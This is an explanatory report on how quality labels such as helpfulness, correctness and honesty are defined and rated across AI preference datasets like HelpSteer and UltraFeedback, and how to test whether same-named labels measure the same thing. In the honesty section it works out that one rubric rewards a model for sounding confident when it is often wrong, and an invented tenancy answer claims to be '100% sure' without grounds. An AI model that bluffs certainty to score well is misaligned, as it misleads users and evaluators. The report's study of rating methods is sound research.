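# When quality labels with the same name from different raters measure different things

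## How quality labels are made and what reward models do with them

Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on quality labels to tell good answers from bad ones. A label is a score or choice that a rater records for a response on a named quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or honesty. Developers use these labels to train assistants and to compare finished systems. The raters may be people recruited for the job, specialists or other language models, and they follow the instructions that the dataset's maker wrote. So two datasets can each have a "helpfulness" column even though their raters produced the scores in quite different ways.

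Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, when they pooled eight datasets to build ArmoRM, a reward model. A reward model learns from labels to score responses, and its scores then guide the training of an assistant. Two of the datasets had helpfulness scores. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored responses using the project's rubric, which is a set of written instructions and a scale for scoring. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, score responses using a different rubric. The ArmoRM team had to decide whether the two sets of scores measured one quality or two, and kept them separate because different judges had followed different rubrics. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't settle the question,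 because different judges using different rubrics can still measure the same quality.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord has kept the deposit and asks what to do. A language model's response accurately lists the legal steps in order but offers no sympathy. Before this response can influence training, a person or a program has to rate it.

Developers who want many human judgments usually use crowdworkers. HelpSteer's annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their guidelines defined each attribute and every level of the scale and included some annotated examples. At least two people then reviewed each annotation.

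Expert raters are used when judging takes knowledge that crowdworkers lack. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the examples of medical images and legal documents, where untrained annotators make systematic mistakes. They also describe two annotators judging the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The one with medical expertise marks it true on two occasions, while the one without it marks it false both times and so is consistent but wrong. In the tenancy case, a housing lawyer would notice a wrong filing deadline that most crowdworkers would miss.

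The third kind of rater is the LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate responses for their UltraFeedback dataset because human feedback was slow and expensive to collect. They gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then received each prompt with all four answers and scored them side by side from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score and a request to explain its ratings. It did this for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a more recent labelling pipeline, took all its templates for generating and rating responses from UltraFeedback.

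A label depends on both the kind of rater and the rater's instructions, so "source" here means the combination of the two, such as crowd workers using one rubric or GPT-4 using another.

Developers can't hire raters for every answer an assistant produces during training, so they use a reward model. It learns to predict the raters' labels from a limited set of responses, then stands in for the raters on new ones. Cui and colleagues used theirs in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes several responses to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant will drift towards whatever quality the raters rewarded.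 For the tenancy answer, that could be legal precision or warmth, and the developers would call either one helpfulness.

Reward models are therefore measuring instruments, though their builders seldom describe them that way. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts that earlier translation and summarisation systems were rewarded for word overlap with a reference text, and learned to produce disfluent text full of the right words. Learned scores eased that problem. Gehrmann also analysed citations and found that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics are largely separate, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing between them. He adds that builders of reward models often generate their training labels with a metric and pay little attention to which one.

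### Scores and choices

Labels come in two formats. An absolute score places one response on a scale. A pairwise choice records which of two responses to the same prompt the rater prefers.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first scored each of two responses on a five-point scale for several attributes. They then compared the two on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They could not choose a tie, and could opt out only by declaring both responses too bad to compare.

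The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness scores. Yet among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better. Annotators were also choosing the better response overall, so they may have considered qualities that the helpfulness score left out. The 45.5% figure alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

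Developers often convert scores into choices by marking the higher-scoring response as the winner, which also loses information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that a pair with scores 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair with scores 2 and 3.

### Two ways to fit a reward model

With absolute scores, developers normally use regression. The reward model reads the prompt and response and outputs a number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the recorded score:

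loss = (predicted score − recorded score)²

If the annotators gave the tenancy answer a 3 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. When near-identical responses received different scores, predicting the average of those scores gives the smallest total loss. A model can also have several outputs, called heads, each learning to predict one label. The regression model Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on all their attributes had five heads.

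With pairwise choices, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. The reward model supplies the scores, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

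loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points contributes a loss of about 0.13. The same pair ranked incorrectly by 2 points contributes about 2.13, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which combined Bradley-Terry with regression, gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on one set of test responses. A regression score keeps the meaning of its rating scale, which in that paper runs from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores can be ordered that way.

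The methods differed little in accuracy when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must rank the better of two responses higher. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, plain Bradley-Terry scored 91.5, and a version of Bradley-Terry that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. The choice of objective seems to matter less than whether the training uses everything the raters recorded.

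Neither formula has a term for the rater or the rubric. The mathematics therefore works whether a developer with two columns called "helpfulness" trains one head on both ("merging") or a separate head for each source ("separating").

### Constructs and the jingle fallacy

Two terms from psychology help describe what could go wrong when labels are merged. A construct is the quality that a label's designers want it to measure, such as helpfulness. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that construct. If a measure is valid, differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct (*Undesirable Biases in NLP*, 2022). Psychologists developed formal ways to assess validity for traits such as personality, which no one can check directly. Validity also depends on context and comes in degrees, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) stresses in a discussion of LLM judges.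 A score could be a decent measure of helpfulness for homework questions and a poor one for requests for comfort.

AI researchers often work with constructs that have no agreed definition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were for phenomena with many competing definitions or no clear one. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as their example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for construct validity. These figures are for benchmarks, but training labels use much the same vocabulary.

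The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), Truman Kelley gave the name "jangle fallacy" to the converse belief, that two measures must differ because their names do. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement". According to Hanfstingl and colleagues, both men blamed a loose connection between theories and the tests that were supposed to measure them.

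*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives a modern example from personality research. Two questionnaires are both meant to measure "orderliness", but one includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would score quite differently on the two. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have nonetheless spent more effort on jangle than on jingle, partly because standard statistics are good at showing that two differently named scales overlap.

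The same text can appear under different names in different papers. Cui and colleagues use "truthful" for answers that stick to the facts and the instructions, and "honesty" for knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. In the sample prompts in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the text under "truthfulness" is an instruction to express uncertainty, and the text under "honesty" is an instruction to be faithful to the facts. These prompts guide the models that write the responses, not the judge that rates them. The swap may be a mistake in an appendix, but anyone who matched the two papers' labels by name would pair the wrong texts.

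### Three questions about raters

Checking for a jingle fallacy means finding out whether raters who use the same label are judging the same quality. Asking only whether the raters agree confuses this with two other questions, whether a rater gives the same rating on a second occasion and whether different raters give the same rating.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Suppose two such annotators score answers to the tenant from 0 to 4. The first gives the accurate, cold answer a 4 and a warm, vague one a 1, while the second gives them a 1 and a 4. Both repeat their scores exactly a month later, so each is consistent, and they disagree because they are judging different qualities. Now suppose they score another pair, in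 which one answer is accurate and kind and the other is wrong and rude. Both give 4 and 0. They agree perfectly even though they are still judging different qualities, because one answer is better on both. A third annotator understands "helpful" as the first does but is tired, and scores the original pair 4 and 1 one day and 2 and 3 the next. The second day's scores make it look as if this annotator is judging a different quality from the first, though both are judging the same one.

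Chew and colleagues make the distinction formal. They write the answer that rater i sincerely believes correct for item j as

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the shared interpretation and δ_ij is this rater's stable departure from it. The label that the rater actually records also depends on how difficult the item is, on steady habits such as strictness, and on passing lapses of attention. A different construct belongs in δ, and careless rating belongs in the lapses. Both lower agreement.

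In a reanalysis of labels from four annotators, how far an annotator departed from the group was evidently a different matter from how consistent that annotator was. The annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items. Two months later, they reviewed their own and each other's labels without knowing whose they were. How often a label departed from the consensus varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. How often annotators rejected their own earlier labels hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied widely between annotators (1.19). With only four annotators, the exact numbers deserve little weight.

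In this report, reliability means self-agreement, or how far repeated measurements by the same source agree. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in an analysis of RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also warn that consistency checks alone cannot reveal that an annotator is measuring a different construct, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass them.

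High agreement between raters can also mislead. Gehrmann prompted several language models with the instructions that human annotators had followed in judging whether an article supports its summary. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% among the human annotators, but none of the prompted models matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time. This suggests that the two models share tendencies that people lack, and that their agreement is weak evidence of validity. It doesn't prove that the models were judging something different from the humans, because the humans matched each other about as often as the models matched them.

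Cleaning the data can also make raters appear to agree more than they did. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement on the raw choices was 0.489 by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar choices for each pair of responses and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. This is a reasonable way to remove careless ratings, but it would also remove ratings from a careful minority who understood the question differently. The higher kappa can't be used to tell which kind was removed.

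The remedy depends on why the ratings differ. More ratings per response will average out lapses of attention, but if raters are judging warmth, more ratings will not measure accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers fix the rating instrument if raters understand the question differently, but see a case for personalised assistants if raters understand it the same way and still want different things.

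## What the written definitions ask raters to judge

Raters who understand "helpful" differently may have followed different instructions. Dataset makers often publish at least part of those instructions, so comparing them is an easy first check for a jingle fallacy.

Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), the study of machine-written text, met the same problem with older systems when scoring summaries and dialogue for qualities such as fluency and coherence. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) credits Howcroft and colleagues (2020) with pointing out a long-standing confusion of terms and definitions that made evaluations impossible to compare. Belz and colleagues later drew up a taxonomy of quality criteria, QCET.

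Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers and describe two faults in how they define quality criteria. Some papers define a criterion clearly but differently from other papers. Others define it so vaguely that annotators can't be sure what it means. The definitions of "fluency" that Hu and colleagues wrote for their own experiments vary widely. A short one covers grammar and good writing. A longer one adds repetition, unfamiliar phrases and complex sentence structure, so a grammatical but repetitive summary could do well on the first and badly on the second. A third defines fluency as whether the text is fluent. Quality labels for AI assistants also have both faults.

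### Helpfulness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately left helpfulness undefined and mostly let crowdworkers interpret it "as they see fit". To create HH-RLHF, a set of pairwise choices from the AI company Anthropic, the crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. The recorded choices therefore don't show whether accuracy or tone decided them. An advantage of this method is that the crowdworkers had started the conversations themselves and knew what they wanted.

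The annotators for *HelpSteer* had to infer what the user wanted, because their prompts came from a vendor or from templates. Their helpfulness scale still depends on the user's wishes. A 4 means the response fits the spirit of the request completely, and a 0 means it missed the essence of what the user wanted. No level mentions factual errors or length, which have their own scales, so annotators had to decide for themselves how far a factual error should also lower helpfulness.

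*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept these levels for a successor dataset with about 1,000 annotators, and added that helpfulness was the "overall quality rating". In one of its scored examples, the prompt ends by asking whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence saying that there are none gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. In another example, a response that attributes eczema to a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance gets 0 for correctness but 1 for helpfulness.

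GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's responses under a rather different definition. Cui and colleagues print only their instruction-following rubric, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* reprints all four, adapted for judging one response at a time. Under the helpfulness rubric, the judge assesses overall quality in terms of correctness and informativeness. A response gets 1 for significant inaccuracies and 2 for potentially confusing errors, however comprehensive it is. An accurate response that meets the task's requirements gets 3, and only greater depth can raise it to 4 or 5. The judge should also consider whether the response is concise.

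Read literally, this rubric would give the one-word answer "No" a 3 out of 5, because it is correct but has no depth, while HelpSteer2's guidelines give it full marks. The UltraFeedback scale also has no obvious score for an answer that is accurate but omits half of what the user asked for. Such an answer has no errors to justify a 1 or 2, and it doesn't meet the requirements for a 3.

UltraFeedback has a second definition of helpfulness in the prompts, or "principles", that guided the responding models. It calls for accurate and relevant content that is also "positive, interesting, engaging". *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) describes a judge model that used the principles as criteria for comparing responses. Under the helpfulness principle, a thorough but dull answer could lose a comparison that it might win under the scoring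 rubric.

The purpose of a label can also change its meaning. OpenAI hired contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors prioritized helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor comparing a thorough response that contains one false claim with a thin but accurate one could reasonably prefer the thorough response when labelling training data and the accurate one in the final evaluations.

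Instructions can even vary within one dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited general annotators and specialists for science, coding and languages other than English. All gave one overall preference from −3 to 3, but the coding specialists also had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles, and the multilingual annotators had to penalise replies in the wrong language. A preference of 2 therefore reflects different considerations in different parts of the dataset.

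OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers helped to label, shows why matching columns by name isn't enough. *HelpSteer* reports that OpenAssistant's annotators rated quality, creativity and humour on five-point scales. The HelpSteer team considered "quality" the closest match to its own "helpfulness". That may well be right, but since the names differ, the case for the match has to rest on what the volunteers were judging.

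### Correctness and truthfulness

HelpSteer2's "correctness" includes completeness, and its guidelines use the heading "Correctness/Completeness". The original HelpSteer also required completeness, but under the heading "Correctness". To earn a 4, a response must do what the prompt asked, include all necessary details, and contain no false or misleading information. A response that is irrelevant or never attempts the task gets a 0.

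*HelpSteer* includes a scored example in which the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response only copies the passage's opening sentence, which says that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. The response gets 1 out of 4 for correctness, although someone who took "correctness" to mean factual accuracy would expect a 4 because the passage supports every word.

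HelpSteer2's annotators also had checkboxes that could help separate these faults, including boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. The guidelines describe a fourth box, for false premises, in two ways. In the overview, annotators tick it when the response fails to address a false premise in the prompt, but in the detailed instructions, they tick it when the prompt has a false premise. If a response corrects the false premise, annotators would leave the box empty under the first description and tick it under the second.

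UltraFeedback's closest label to "correctness" is truthfulness. To score it, the judge looks for three kinds of "hallucination": claims that conflict with established knowledge, material that departs from the instructions or input, and contradictions within the response. A response with none of these gets 5 even if it leaves things out, so the copied sentence about blue light should get full marks.

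GPT-4 could penalise omissions under instruction-following instead. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a response about when to take vitamin D gets 3 out of 5 for instruction-following, partly because it lacks detail. The two datasets also penalise self-contradiction under different labels. If a character in a story is an only child on the first page and has a sister on the second, HelpSteer's annotators should lower the coherence score, while UltraFeedback's judge should lower the truthfulness score.

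HelpSteer's correctness therefore overlaps with at least two UltraFeedback labels, and treating it as another name for truthfulness would lose the part about completeness.

Later papers have added their own definitions. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for LLM judges, lists "correctness" and "completeness" as separate criteria for UltraFeedback, although neither is one of the dataset's original labels. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses GPT-4's scores to label each response correct or incorrect. To count as correct, a response to a prompt from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, must score 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. A response to a prompt from Evol-Instruct, another collection, must score at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction-following. An Evol-Instruct response that GPT-4 gave a 3 for helpfulness would therefore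 count as incorrect, even though UltraFeedback's helpfulness scale gives that score the heading "Correct".

### Honesty

Honesty could mean sincerity (saying what one believes) or expressing as much confidence as one's knowledge justifies. Both differ from accuracy, because a sincere and suitably cautious speaker can still be wrong.

Most of these datasets don't score honesty separately. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more "helpful and honest" reply, so one choice covers both qualities. Bai and colleagues say they didn't focus explicitly on honesty because they believed techniques other than pure human feedback might work better for it. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have no honesty scale. HelpSteer2's annotators could record how confident they were in a correctness score, but this doesn't measure how certain the response sounds. Under one instruction, which comes close to honesty, a response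 that declines to answer because it lacks internet access should score higher than one that makes up facts, but the guidelines don't specify on which scale.

The rubric for UltraFeedback's honesty scale requires the judge to check whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. Phrases such as "I guess", refusals and low stated percentages count as signs of uncertainty, and a response with none of these counts as confident.

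| Accuracy of the response | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 |
| Minor errors | 3 | 4, or 5 if it identifies them precisely |
| Significant errors | 2 | 3 |
| Entirely wrong | 1 | 2 |

A response that says "I don't know" or declines to answer gets 3.

This score is best understood as accuracy adjusted for expressed confidence, because accuracy affects it more. A confident response can score four points higher if it is right than if it is entirely wrong. Changing its confidence without changing its accuracy usually moves the score by one point, and by two at most.

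The adjustment can also reward bluffing. Take a model whose answers are either correct or entirely wrong, and let p be the probability that it is correct. If the judge follows the rubric exactly, the average honesty scores are:

confident answer: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

uncertain answer: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

"I don't know": 3

At p = 0.6, the confident answer averages 3.4, the uncertain one 3.2 and "I don't know" 3. At p = 0.4, the averages are 2.6, 2.8 and 3. The uncertain answer never has the highest average alone, and it ties for highest only at p = 0.5, where all three are equal. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore score best on "honesty" by sounding confident. This holds only for answers that are wholly right or wholly wrong. For an answer with minor errors, admitting doubt raises the score.

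*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) instead ties a model's stated confidence to an estimate of how often its sampled answers to a question are correct. If that estimate is 90%, one of the paper's methods trains the model to say that it is about 90% confident before giving its answer. By that standard, the 60% model should say that it is about 60% confident, whether or not this particular answer is right.

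Neither approach tests sincerity. UltraFeedback's rubric gives a 1 to a model that has picked up a wrong date and repeats it in good faith, and a 5 to a model that asserts something it believes to be false but happens to be right. The judge sees the response but has no access to the model's beliefs. Cui and colleagues assessed honesty on two prompt collections that contain reference answers, because these make it easier to judge whether a response's uncertainty matches its accuracy. But a reference answer gives the truth, which may differ from what the model believes. The MASK benchmark (2025) separately measures whether a model says what it believes and whether it is right. Bai and colleagues make a related distinction between representing evidence faithfully and "honest self-representation", which they expected to need more work.

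*TCIA* (2025), a paper on generating instructions for training, uses nearly the same rubric text to score what it calls "Uncertainty", which is arguably the better name.

Small changes to the rubric's text can also matter. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open project for training language models, prints an adapted version that lets the judge answer "N/A". The version in *ActiveUltraFeedback* requires a whole number from 1 to 5. A judge rating the honesty of a limerick could therefore decline to give a score under the first version but would have to choose a number under the second.

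### One answer under several rubrics

Suppose the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit asks for the steps to get it back, and an assistant replies, "Send your landlord a written demand for the deposit. I am 100% sure this is the right first step."

This example assumes this is the right first step where the tenant lives. The answer omits everything after it, including what evidence to gather and how to bring a claim. It is also overconfident, because the rules vary from place to place and the tenant hasn't said where the flat is. The scores below are the author's reading of the rubrics, and no rater produced them.

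| Label | Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness | 0–4 | 2 | Useful, but leaves much of the request unmet |
| HelpSteer2 correctness | 0–4 | 1 | No false claims, but mostly incomplete |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness | 1–5 | 3 | No errors and little depth |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 1–5 | 2 | Covers one step of several |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 1–5 | 5 | No hallucination |
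| UltraFeedback honesty | 1–5 | 5 | Correct and confident |

The answer scores 1 for correctness, one point above the minimum, and the maximum for truthfulness. A rater could defend a 2 for correctness, since that level allows for missing details. But the description of that level begins with a mix of correct and incorrect information, and this answer contains nothing incorrect. The blue-light example also supports a 1.

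The honesty score is the strangest, since the answer gets full marks despite claiming a certainty it has no grounds for. The rubric compares confidence with correctness, and the advice is correct, though a strict judge might treat the missing location as a minor error and give it a 3. Under the approach in *Alignment for Honesty*, the result would depend on how often the model gets this kind of question right. If it does so 60% of the time, "100% sure" overstates its reliability by 40 percentage points. A rater judging sincerity couldn't score the answer without finding out what the model believed.

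HH-RLHF and InstructGPT compare responses, so the example needs a second one, which lists every step but gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim. An HH-RLHF crowdworker could choose either response and might not notice the mistake. An InstructGPT contractor who did notice it could still prefer the longer response when labeling training data, where helpfulness came first, and the shorter one in the final evaluation.

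### From wording to behaviour

The definitions describe what raters were supposed to do, so different wording doesn't prove that raters behaved differently. A hurried HelpSteer annotator might take "correctness" to mean factual accuracy and give the tenancy answer a 4. GPT-4 might give the same answer a lower truthfulness score because the answer seems inadequate. Either mistake would make the two labels more alike than their definitions are. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had no definition of helpfulness but may still have shared a fairly consistent idea of it.

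Human raters also learned from more than the published rubrics. HelpSteer's annotators took a training course and then a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer2's full guidelines contain more examples than its paper prints, and Wang, Dong and colleagues worked with their vendor during the project to clarify difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. After these and other improvements, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 by weighted kappa. Some of the rise may have come from raters understanding the question more similarly, but the team also filtered out disagreement, as it later did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

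## How to tell a different construct from a noisy rater

If two rubrics differ, their labels may measure different things, but testing this requires scores. Suppose a crowd and an LLM judge score the same responses for helpfulness, and their scores correlate at 0.35, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The crowd and the judge may be judging different qualities, or they may be judging the same quality, with careless crowdworkers adding noise that lowers the correlation.

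### Reliability as a ceiling

Random error lowers correlations. If the crowd's scores contain a lot of it, no other scores can match them closely, even scores for exactly the same quality. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives as:

R_xy = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, and R_xy is an estimate of what the correlation would be without random error. In this formula, reliability is the share of score variation that doesn't come from random error. One way to estimate it is to have a source score the same responses twice, independently, and correlate the results.

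The formula treats each recorded score as a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they widen the spread of each set of scores without changing how the two sets vary together. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, so the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(r_xx × r_yy). It can't exceed that factor, because the true correlation can't exceed 1.

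In an invented example, the crowd's reliability is 0.60 and the judge's is 0.90, so the ceiling on their observed correlation is √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.73. Correction raises an observed correlation of 0.70 to 0.95, which is almost full agreement. It raises one of 0.35 to only 0.48, so random error explains only part of the disagreement.

Schumacker quotes a rule from the statistician Karl Jöreskog that a corrected correlation near 1 means two tests measure the same trait. The rule holds only for the responses in the sample. If the accurate responses in that sample also happen to be the warm ones, scores for accuracy and warmth will correlate almost perfectly.

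The reliability figure must also be for the same scores that were correlated. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports separate figures for how well a typical rater matches the rest of a panel and for how reliable the panel's average is. Averages are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose the crowd's reliability of 0.60 is for one worker, but the correlation of 0.70 uses averages of five workers. The standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the average a reliability of 0.88. This raises the ceiling to 0.89 and lowers the corrected correlation from 0.95 to 0.79.

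Underestimating reliability has the opposite effect. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that low reliability estimates for short questionnaires inflated the corrected correlations. In the invented example, an estimate of 0.30 for the crowd would raise a correlation of 0.35 to 0.67 and one of 0.70 to 1.35, which is impossible. Impossible values are better read as a sign that an estimate or an assumption is wrong, although Schumacker advises reporting them as 1.

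Human scores can be so unreliable that a low correlation with them means very little. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, randomly split the human raters for each occupation into two halves and found that the halves' average scores barely correlated. The estimated reliability was 0.093, which caps the correlation with even an error-free score at about 0.30. According to the audit, this calculation mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks sampled for each occupation, and cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response.

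### Comparing several qualities at once

A corrected correlation of 0.48 suggests that the crowd and the judge aren't measuring quite the same thing, but it doesn't show what either is measuring. Comparing several labels helps with that. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and examining all the correlations together. For quality labels, the traits are qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the methods are the sources of the labels, such as the crowd and the judge.

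The next table extends the invented example, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Crowd helpfulness | Crowd correctness | Judge helpfulness | Judge correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd helpfulness | (0.60) | | | |
| Crowd correctness | 0.50 | (0.60) | | |
| Judge helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.40 | (0.90) | |
| Judge correctness | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement, convergent validity, is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. The correlation is reasonably high for correctness (0.55) and lower for helpfulness (0.35).

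They also require discriminant validity, which means that a measure should be distinguishable from measures of other traits. The crowd's correctness scores correlate more with the judge's correctness scores (0.55) than with its helpfulness scores (0.40), as they should. But the crowd's helpfulness scores fail this test, because they also correlate more with the judge's correctness scores (0.45) than with its helpfulness scores (0.35). Matching these helpfulness labels by name would therefore give the weaker match.

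Random rating error doesn't explain this failure, because both of the judge's labels have a reliability of 0.90, and the correlations corrected for unreliability are 0.61 with correctness and 0.48 with helpfulness. Chance might explain it in a small sample. With 100 responses, each correlation has a standard error of 0.08 or 0.09, so a gap of 0.10 would be weak evidence. With 2,000 responses, the standard errors are about 0.02, so the same gap would be stronger evidence. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the 1959 method had no formal test for such gaps and relied on correlations that still contained measurement error. Their updated version uses several questions for each trait, estimates the correlations without measurement error and tests the differences between them.

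If the gap is real, the crowd may be calling answers helpful mainly when they are correct, while the judge rewards something else, such as depth. But even a correlation of 0.61 is well short of 1, so the crowd's "helpfulness" isn't simply the same thing as the judge's "correctness". The correlations also don't show which source is measuring helpfulness. When two methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to consider that neither measures the trait properly, that only one does, or that the trait isn't a single thing. The last is a serious possibility for helpfulness, which could be a loose bundle of accuracy, completeness and tone.

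A harder requirement is that two measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method. In the example, the judge's helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.70, well above the 0.35 between the two sources' helpfulness scores. The higher correlation could come from a halo effect, in which one overall impression affects a rater's scores on separate qualities, or from a real tendency for helpful answers to be correct. If the tendency is real, the two qualities should also correlate across sources. After correction, they correlate at 0.78 within the judge's scores and at 0.54 and 0.61 across sources, so some of the link is probably real and some may be peculiar to the judge.

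Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed these tests badly. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word test had a reliability of 0.28, but correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two courtesy measures to only about 0.27.

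Campbell and Fiske's final requirement is that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three traits, so the invented table is too small. They also recommend including traits that should be independent. Helpfulness and correctness are a poor pair for this, since UltraFeedback's rubric makes correctness part of helpfulness. Adding a label such as HelpSteer's verbosity would make the comparison more informative.

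Researchers seldom run such checks on labels from LLMs. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks from leading journals in which social scientists had used an LLM to measure a social concept. For most tasks, the researchers compared the LLM's output with another measure of the same concept, usually human annotations. They rarely checked whether the output measured a related concept instead. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind.

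### Why a stricter rater isn't measuring something else

Suppose the judge gives every response exactly one point less than the crowd does. The two never give the same score, yet their scores correlate perfectly. The judge is stricter, but nothing suggests it is judging a different quality.

Measurement invariance is a more exact way to describe this. An instrument has it if it relates to its construct in the same way for every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss it for personality tests given to people and LLMs, using the model

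X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

For ratings, X_i is the score on question i of a rubric, and ξ is the response's true level of the construct, such as helpfulness. The intercept α_i is the baseline score for that question, the loading λ_i is how much the score changes with the construct, and ε_i is leftover noise. Under full invariance, two equally helpful responses have the same distribution of scores whichever source rates them.

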